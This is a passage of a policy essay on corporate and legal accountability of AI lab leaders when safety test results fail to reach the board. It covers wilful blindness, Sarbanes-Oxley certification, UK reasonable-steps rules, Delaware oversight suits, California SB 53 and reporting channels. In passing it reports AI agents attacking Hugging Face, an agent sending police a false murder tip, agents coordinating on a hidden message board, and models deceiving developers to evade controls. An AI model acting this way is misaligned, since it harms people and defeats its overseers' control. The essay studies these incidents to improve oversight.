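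Courts treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In the leading US case, a company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer in Hong Kong made by SEB, a French competitor, and copied everything except its appearance. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale outside the United States. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it was a copy, and he found no problem.

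In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately acted to avoid learning it. The court stressed that recklessness and negligence are not enough. This was a civil patent case, but the court took the idea from criminal law.

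This rule does little to make a leader look for problems he does not already suspect. In the model, the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious problem. That is not a high probability, so he can skip the check without being wilfully blind.

In the avoidance version of the invented example, the lab leader might escape conviction for a similar reason. He asked not to be sent raw test numbers in writing months before anyone had tested the new model, so a prosecutor would have to show that he already expected bad results. The awkward meeting about the previous model is some evidence of that. Just before the launch, he turned down the team lead's offer to take him through the figures, but a jury might see that as a failure to ask rather than a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

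### Signing for the reporting system

Sarbanes-Oxley deals with ignorance earlier, by making leaders vouch for the system meant to inform them. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report is not misleading, that they have designed controls to make sure others in the company tell them material information, and that they have recently evaluated those controls. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by staff who have a significant role in the controls.

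A chief executive who signs this and later says that nobody told him about a problem gives people reason to question his controls. But the certificate does not make him liable for every failure. The Act's criminal penalties are up to 10 years in prison for certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet the requirements, and up to 20 years for doing so wilfully. An officer who honestly believed that a bad system worked has not committed this crime.

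Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under these criminal provisions. Five of his former finance chiefs admitted taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, in a civil suit by shareholders, an Alabama judge found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. His signatures did not prove what he knew, so the result depended on who had to prove it and to what standard.

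Investors may not have expected much from signatures either. In 2002, shortly before the Act passed, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. The finance professor Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that the stock market did not react noticeably, whether or not a company's executives certified on time. But share prices are an indirect measure and cannot show whether executives asked more questions before they signed.

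### Reasonable steps

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. It now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent it.

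The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate, but not that the manager knew about the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began. The regime therefore resembles the third rule in the model, which penalises leaders for not checking and spares those who checked and found nothing.

In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. The main supplier had confirmed in writing to TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, that it was ready. In 2023 a British regulator fined him £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB adequately checked the supplier's readiness. Under Delaware law, a director who relied on such a letter would probably not have been liable. Abarca was an officer, not a director, but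 a shareholder bringing an oversight claim against him under that law would still have had to prove bad faith.

The Financial Conduct Authority's rules forbid managers from insuring themselves against these fines, although a policy can pay for their defence. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The regime also produces a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the government proposed to halve its administrative burden.

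### The same launch under each rule

None of these rules was written for safety tests at an AI lab. The table assumes that each one covers such tests, and that the lab broke a legal requirement by releasing the model after it failed 12 of 40 trials.

| Case | Wilful blindness | Certified reporting system | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | The chief executive is safe unless he strongly suspected a bad result. | He cannot truthfully sign, and commits a crime if he signs knowing that there is no system. | He is liable, because setting up a channel was the obvious step. |
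| Honest loss | Nobody is liable. | He is safe if he honestly believed that the system worked. | He may be liable if he should have asked for the figures. |
| Concealment | The vice president actually knew, so the rule is not needed for her. The chief executive is safe. | He is safe. She is exposed if she signed a certificate of her own. | He is safe if he had a sensible way to check her reports. She is liable if she is a senior manager. |
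| Avoidance | He is liable if he expected bad results and acted to avoid them. | He is exposed, because he told staff to keep material information from reaching him in writing. | He is liable, whatever his motive was. |

Sarbanes-Oxley requires certifications only from the chief executive and the chief financial officer, but many companies back these up by asking lower-ranking managers to sign similar statements. Such a statement would help most in the concealment case. The vice president would have to decide whether to sign a statement that she had passed on all the important results, and if she signed falsely, the lab would have good evidence against her.

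Outside directors are less exposed. They do not sign the section 302 certificate. The British regime covers the chair of the board and the heads of its main committees, while other outside directors need only follow some general rules of conduct. At the invented lab, the head of a safety committee could be liable for accepting one page a quarter without ever asking for the numbers behind it, but the committee's other members would not be.

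The rules differ most in the honest-loss case, where the outcome depends on how much checking is reasonable. No chief executive could read every test result, but he could ask for the failure rate and the limit for each of the few abilities that might stop a launch, and ask whether anybody had retested the model since engineers added the filter. Asking would take a few minutes, and in this case the answers would have shown that the lab was not ready to release the model.

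## Which of these rules reach the leaders of AI labs?

Delaware's duty of oversight covers the directors and officers of most major US labs, because most of these labs are Delaware companies. The responsible corporate officer doctrine hardly reaches them, since no US law makes it a crime to release an AI model that failed a safety test. New safety laws in California and New York require labs to publish safety plans, but they penalize the company, not the people who run it. These laws may still affect leaders indirectly. A lab that breaks its own safety plan now also breaks California law, so shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring lawbreaking, which is a stronger claim than accusing them of ignoring a business risk.

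### Where the labs are incorporated

Directors' duties depend on where their company is incorporated, wherever it has its offices.

| Lab | Legal form | Who could sue over poor oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, with publicly traded shares since November 2026 | Any shareholder, including members of the public |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit foundation | The foundation, and investors and staff who hold shares |
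| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed Delaware company | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Listed Delaware company | Its shareholders |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, a Texas company | SpaceX's shareholders, under Texas law |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company is one, and OpenAI completed its conversion into one in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This structure gives directors more freedom to put safety before profit, but it gives the public no right to sue them. Only shareholders can claim that directors struck the wrong balance, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Delaware law treats striking the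 wrong balance as carelessness, not disloyalty, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore excuse directors from paying damages for it.

The 2% minimum should not apply to an oversight claim, because that claim is about bad faith. The legal form might even help the shareholder. Anthropic describes its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025 that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. Directors of either company would struggle to argue that safety was not mission-critical. However, experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

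The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, so it could act against a board that neglected safety. But the Foundation also depends on what executives tell it, and former OpenAI directors have testified that Altman misled them. Fortune reports that Jesse Fried, a law professor who studied such arrangements with Idan Reiter, thinks OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem.

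### What Anthropic's share offering changed

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion. Its earlier shareholders were mostly founders, staff and large investors, who had little reason to sue a board they had chosen to back. Now that anyone can buy a share, law firms that specialise in derivative suits can easily find a shareholder to represent.

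The offering also lowered the stake shareholders need to challenge how the board balances profit against public benefit. In a listed company, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. But a shareholder bringing a derivative suit must have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, so someone who first bought them in November could not bring one over a model that Anthropic released that summer.

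Federal law on share offerings may matter more for leaders who were not told of a risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company's directors, and the officers who signed its registration statement, if the statement was materially misleading. Directors can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Suppose the invented lab had told investors in its registration statement that its models met its safety limits, while the 12 failures were in a spreadsheet. Directors who never asked about the tests could be liable even though they did not know about the failures.

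This is close to Britain's reasonable-steps rule for senior bankers. But section 11 protects investors who lost money, not people the model hurt, and it applies only to what the lab said when it sold the shares.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders could not vote down a derivative suit, because a shareholder does not need a vote to bring one. Their control might even help a shareholder who had to show that directors could not impartially judge a claim against the founders.

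### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. It now owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and planned a share offering for June 2026. In 2025 Texas made it harder to sue the directors of listed companies. A shareholder has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A listed company can also require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit, as Tesla did in 2025. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but 3% of a company worth $1 trillion is $30 billion of shares.

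Directors who knowingly let a company break the law would be exposed to liability in both Delaware and Texas. The states might differ on directors who never set up a channel for risk information to reach them. In the Blue Bell case, Delaware's highest court was willing to infer bad faith from board minutes that never mentioned food safety. Texas courts have decided few oversight cases, so it is unclear whether they would accept this inference as evidence of intentional misconduct. If SpaceX used the 3% rule, the question might never reach Texas courts.

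### Oversight suits over AI so far

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. Shareholders have sued over AI elsewhere, but their complaints are about models' training data, not dangerous abilities.

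The most prominent case is a suit that Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed in a California federal court on 11 November 2026. Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026) reports that Rosen accuses 13 directors and officers of letting Google train AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back about $170 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) adds that he wants the court to order better oversight of copyright and biometric privacy law. Alphabet had not responded in court by late November.

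Rosen says the board ignored red flags, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes his complaint about a "tidal wave of litigation". The flags include earlier lawsuits by authors, artists and musicians. These were public and hard for a board to miss, so Rosen has less need to prove that a particular report reached the directors. The directors could reply that they believed the training was legal, which would be a good answer to an accusation of bad faith if they had taken advice. Rosen must also show that at least half of Alphabet's ten directors could not judge the claim impartially. He could point out that the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who are both directors and defendants, hold more than half the shareholder votes.

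Rosen accuses the directors of adopting an illegal strategy, not of failing to hear about one, so the case will offer little guidance on liability for safety evidence that staff softened or hid. He and the same law firm had already made similar claims in a suit against Apple's leaders, as Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* show.

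Another Alphabet suit is closer to a traditional oversight claim. In September 2026 an Oklahoma police pension fund accused the directors of ignoring repeated privacy violations and failing to set up controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). But in 2025 Alphabet had agreed to spend at least $500 million on compliance and create a board committee for risk and compliance to settle an earlier shareholder suit. The committee makes it harder to claim that the board has no way to learn of legal problems, much as Boeing's safety committee helped its directors.

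A privacy case has also come closest to a full trial. Meta's shareholders accused its directors of letting the company break a 2012 federal order to protect users' data. The directors settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of trial. Those shareholders could point to a specific legal order, while labs' shareholders had nothing similar on model safety until 2026.

### What California requires

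California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The bill addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

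AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. A large lab must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

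A lab could do all of this without showing its directors any of the documents. The framework has to describe the lab's internal governance, but the law does not specify what the board must see.

The exception is a rule about staff warnings. A large lab must let employees who work on these risks report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. The lab must update the employee every month. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

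This rule would help most with concealment. In the invented lab, the team lead could file a report giving the 30% failure rate, the 20% limit and the fact that nobody had tested the filter, so the vice president could no longer keep the figures from the directors by leaving them off a slide. The rule would help less with information lost through honest mistakes, because the team lead might not realise that anyone above her had misunderstood the result. It could also be slow. If she filed the report just after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not see it for almost three months, and the lab could release the model before then.

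The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this sense, and whether they did is debatable.

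The 15 days also start only when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab with poor monitoring may have nothing to report. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes how an Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered labs to disclose incidents immediately, but the order also covers only incidents they know about.

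Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the main duties. The lab, not its leaders, pays these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a lab that just meets the revenue threshold. They don't apply to the rule about sharing staff warnings, which is in a separate part of the law, though an employee can sue over a breach of that part.

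### New York, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. She had worried that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and lower penalties. Labs must report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the attorney general can enforce some duties, according to Davis Polk. The Act has no equivalent of California's channel for anonymous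 warnings.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign the safety chapter must decide who oversees risk management, such as a board committee, and who assures the board or a similar body that the risk management is working. This comes closer than either US state law to requiring a channel for risk information to reach a company's leaders, but it lets the company design that channel.

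In the White House accord of September 2026, AI company leaders promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety, according to Tsetis's *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). In December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

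| Rule | What must reach the board | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anonymous staff warnings, at least quarterly | The lab, up to $1 million per violation of the main duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific report | The lab, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Assurance that risk management works, if the lab signed the code | The lab, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
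| White House accord | Enough for board-level oversight of safety | Nobody |

The New York figures come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which adds that people harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act.

Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making public commitments they do not keep. It can also seek an order against an executive who had the authority to control the deceptive practice, even one who did not know about it. To make the executive pay, it generally has to show knowledge, reckless indifference or deliberate avoidance. In 2023, an FTC order over poor data security at the alcohol delivery company Drizly required its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up security programmes at certain companies he might later run. A similar order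 against the head of an AI lab would be a mild penalty, but the FTC would not have to prove what the executive had been told.

### Do safety laws make AI risk a legal risk?

Delaware judges are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for ignoring business risks, as the SolarWinds case showed. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that SB 53 turns some AI risks from business risks into legal ones. It focuses mainly on AI systems that improve themselves, and advises companies' lawyers to present the safety of these systems to the board as a compliance matter. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, that self-improving AI is the core of the company's business plan, makes this argument more pressing.

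The argument works well for the invented lab. Suppose its published framework says it will not release a model with a failure rate above 20% until it has retested the model with new protections. Releasing the model without that retest would then break California law, so directors who had received the team lead's email could no longer reply that the limit was only the lab's own rule.

It would not make much difference to directors who never received the email. A shareholder would still have to show bad faith, and nobody learns from a green mark that the lab is breaking the law. The Stanford article accepts this. It says a board has a governance problem if its lawyers never mentioned SB 53, and a bad faith problem if it heard about the law and ignored it. Shareholders might still argue that a board with no system for checking compliance with such an important law had made no effort at oversight.

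Labs also write the frameworks they have to follow, and they can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A framework that promises to "consider" test results is harder to break than one that sets a firm limit. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend the vaguer version, even though it gives directors less information about whether a model is safe. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards, but California's law mostly leaves the content to the labs.

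Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law just because the fine is small. But a $1 million fine would hardly justify the cost of a derivative suit, so a shareholder would need to show that the violation led to larger losses, such as payments to victims.

The argument is reasonable but untested. The Stanford article notes that no court has treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission-critical, and that breaking SB 53 would be only one piece of evidence in an oversight case. The article wrongly suggests that the Office of Emergency Services imposes the law's penalties. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to ask a court for them.

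### The engineer who says xAI fired him before a safety briefing

Whistleblower claims can show what happened to a warning inside a lab even if no shareholder sues. Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a senior post, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safeguards on Grok. He also says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

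If this is true, it is close to concealment. A manager would have kept safety evidence from the company's leaders by firing the person who was about to present it, and those leaders could truthfully say they had not heard the presentation. But Ba may have had another reason for firing him, and no court has yet decided whose account is right.

Kim cannot rely on SB 53 because it took effect after he lost his job. California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. This may be why he argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Under SB 53, an employee in a similar position today could rely on having warned of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without identifying an illegal act. If she showed that her warning contributed to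 her dismissal, the lab would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That might still not cover everyone who warns about safety. A complaint that a lab gives safety too little priority may be too general to reveal a specific danger. The new protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who came across the spreadsheet would have to rely on the older law.

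### Why Park does not carry over

The Park doctrine needs an underlying offence, such as shipping contaminated food, and there is no equivalent crime of releasing a dangerous AI model. A lab can break SB 53 by failing to publish a report or follow its framework, but this leads to a civil penalty, not a conviction.

State legislatures have passed two bans on unsafe releases, but neither became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar ban, but the amendments removed it. Both bans carried civil penalties, so they would not have supported a Park prosecution either, but a later legislature could have added a criminal penalty.

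Park may already apply to some AI products. The FDA regulates software that companies sell to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and shipping an adulterated or misbranded device is a crime under the same Act. An executive at a lab that sold a faulty diagnostic model could in theory be convicted without knowing about the fault. A general-purpose chatbot is usually outside these rules, even if people ask it about their health.

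A legislature that wanted to extend Park to AI labs could make it a crime for a company to break one of the duties in SB 53. They are not equally suitable:

| Duty | As an underlying offence |
|---|---|
| Follow the published framework | This is the closest to a ban on unsafe products, but labs could avoid it by writing vaguer frameworks. |
| Report incidents on time | The deadline is clear, but it starts only when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab that does not look may commit no offence. |
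| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | This would catch a false safety report, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. |
| Share staff warnings with officers and directors | Prosecutors could easily check whether the lab had done this, but it covers only warnings that staff chose to file. |

The last of these would fit the problem best. An officer can control whether the quarterly briefing takes place, so it is fairer to punish her for a missing briefing than for a test result that a subordinate forged. But the directors can still learn very little from a briefing held on time, because the team lead has to file a warning first.

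California's courts might be able to reach executives without a new crime. In People v. Roscoe (2008), a state appeals court used the responsible corporate officer doctrine to hold two executives personally liable for civil penalties over an underground fuel tank. The attorney general could try the same argument against a lab's chief executive, but it would be difficult because SB 53 makes "a large frontier developer" liable and does not mention officers. Courts may also be less willing to apply the doctrine to a late report than to a leaking tank.

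### Proposals to make executives liable

In September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when the models are misused. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would encourage companies to prevent harm such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. A law that punished only companies would change little for their leaders, unless it created the kind of offence to which the Park doctrine applies.

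Strict liability for companies has also gained support, but Kahn warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The warning about open source is serious because a developer who publishes a model cannot control how others use it or easily withdraw it.

Giorgos Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants executives to be liable too. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and writes that his legal responsibility made him look for problems before staff "smoothed over" the bad news. His experience supports the idea that personal liability makes leaders ask more questions. But this is one founder's account, and he does not describe any problem he found this way.

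Tsetis's proposal is also narrower than the law that he says kept him awake. He would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore warnings, hide problems or give their safety teams too little money. All but the last depend on the leader having heard of a danger or problem. In the honest-loss case, the chief executive would probably escape punishment under this rule, so it would give him less reason to check the vice president's summary than food and drug law gives an executive in Tsetis's industry.

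Hasnas and Petrin's objections to punishing blameless executives apply to AI labs too, and federal policy since 2025 has discouraged prosecuting crimes that do not require knowledge. Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in food. Inspectors know how to look for rats, and companies can test for listeria, but experts do not agree on how to test an advanced model for safety. A crime based on unreasonable risk would leave executives guessing what a jury might later consider unreasonable. A crime based on a fixed test score would be clearer, but the score might measure the danger poorly, and labs would have a reason to train models to pass the test.

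## What reporting structure would get the evidence to the top?

A lab's directors are much more likely to hear about a dangerous test result if it can reach them by two routes that no single manager controls. AI labs already have some of the necessary channels and checks, including board committees, safety officers, staff hotlines and outside reviewers. But executives still decide most of what the directors see, and few labs have promised to have internal auditors check its accuracy.

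### What labs have now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for internal audit. The table shows how three labs did on the criteria that most affect what directors hear.

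| What the framework promises | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| A board committee for AI risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Risk reports to senior managers and the board | 75% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% | 75% | 90% |

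These scores measure what the companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so Meta and Amazon, which both scored 0%, probably have internal auditors whom their AI frameworks don't mention. xAI scored 75% for protecting staff who speak up, but Devin Kim says in his lawsuit that the company fired him just before he was due to brief its leaders on safety.

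Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules since the assessment was first published in December 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees receive each risk report in full, so many people could notice if the published version left out something important.

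In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate. Its lawyers oversee changes to the framework and help decide when to assess it, so the assessment is not independent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, while preparing a new version of its separate Preparedness Framework, the company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training to strengthen its safeguards. Neither Anthropic's July policy nor OpenAI's May framework sets up an internal audit team that reports to the board.

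OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). But the committee can use this power only if it hears about the concerns in time.

### Adding a second route

In the earlier calculation, a warning passed through four people who were each 80% reliable, and it reached the directors intact 41% of the time. Suppose the lab adds a direct line from the test team to the board's safety committee, and this line works 60% of the time. Both routes then fail about 24% of the time (0.59 × 0.4), so at least one succeeds about 76% of the time. Without the direct line, each of the four people would have to be about 93.5% reliable to achieve the same result.

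This assumes that a failure on one route doesn't make a failure on the other more likely. Suppose instead that the vice president for safety also decides which results may go down the direct line. She lets a warning through on both routes 80% of the time, and the rest of the direct line works 75% of the time, so that line is still 60% reliable. When she lets a warning through, the other three people in the chain deliver it 51% of the time. Overall, a warning gets through by at least one route 0.8 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.25), or about 70%, of the time. That total can't exceed her 80%, however reliable everyone else becomes.

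| Situation | Chain alone | With a direct line she cannot block | With a direct line she can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person is 80% reliable | 41% | 76% | 70% |
| Launch pressure cuts this to 65% | 18% | 67% | 53% |
| The vice president hides the result | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Letting one person control both routes reduces their effectiveness by only six percentage points on average. The reduction is larger just before a launch, when warnings matter most, and the direct line becomes useless in the case of concealment. A lab considering a new channel should therefore ask who could block it before asking how well it works under normal conditions.

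No second route helps if the lab never ran the test, or if the tester wrote down the wrong number.

### A safety officer who can go to the board

The simplest second route to the board is a senior safety officer who can speak to the directors without the chief executive's permission. Among the large labs, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest. But this officer also approves releases, oversees compliance with the company's scaling policy and receives staff complaints about breaches of it. An officer who has just approved a release is badly placed to tell the board that it was a mistake.

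After the Challenger disaster, NASA tried a similar remedy by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, as the Rogers commission had recommended. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff depended for their funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. They had attended meetings about the foam during the flight but had not challenged the managers' conclusions. Reporting directly to the administrator was not enough, because the safety office lacked the independence to give him unwelcome information.

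### Three lines of defence

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the three lines of defence, a model that many companies, especially banks, use to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. The first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

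At the invented lab, the people who build and launch the model would be the first line. The vice president for safety and the test team would be the second. The lab would need to add an audit team as the third. The vice president would tell the directors how dangerous the model is, and the head of audit would tell them how far to trust her assessment.

The model fails if roles blur. In 2013 a commission of the British Parliament concluded that the model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis, because responsibilities overlapped and the checkers lacked the status to challenge the people making money. A lab would have the same problem if the vice president's bonus depended on launching on time.

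Internal audit would also be too slow to carry individual warnings. Major AI models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an auditor who visited once a year would miss about two launches in three. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, since test methods go out of date faster than rules about who can stop a release. Even auditors who aren't AI experts could check, for instance, whether the last ten failed tests reached everyone who was supposed to see them.

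Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. The studies found correlations in other industries, and well-run companies may just be more likely to have good auditors. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest internal audit score of the twelve developers, but only 50%, because it was unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure.

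### Triggers that nobody has to pull

Most of the labs' existing triggers depend on someone's judgement. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if a model is "highly capable" and the published version omits too much for outsiders to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar, and company insiders or the Trust decide whether the second is met. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

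OpenAI's incident plan has procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how serious it is and which teams to tell. A plan like this does not help if the people who see the first signs don't recognise them as an incident. That may have happened in June 2026, when on-call staff traced an alert to agents using a hidden message board and let the test continue.

With a fixed trigger, nobody has to decide whether to report a test result. The lab sets a threshold in advance, and when a result crosses it, software sends the result to the safety officer, the head of audit and the chair of the board's safety committee at the same time. Boeing's 24-hour target for telling directors about serious incidents had a similar purpose, but it relied on people to report them.

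Fixed triggers produce false alarms. A model with a true failure rate of 15% would still exceed the invented lab's 20% limit in about one of every seven 40-trial tests. A lab with 20 such tests would send the committee nearly three false alarms per launch, and its members might soon stop reading them. Running 400 trials per test would reduce the false alarms for the same model to fewer than one in 200 tests.

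Managers can also hide a bad result by repeating the test. A model that fails 30% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing a test of 40 trials. A manager who ran the test five times would have a 44% chance of getting at least one pass to show the board. The software should therefore send the first result at once and add later ones to it. It should also send an alert if a required test has no result by a set date, because otherwise managers could avoid the trigger by not running the test. Only the committee should be able to change the limit or the list of required tests.

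### Keeping the result with the summary

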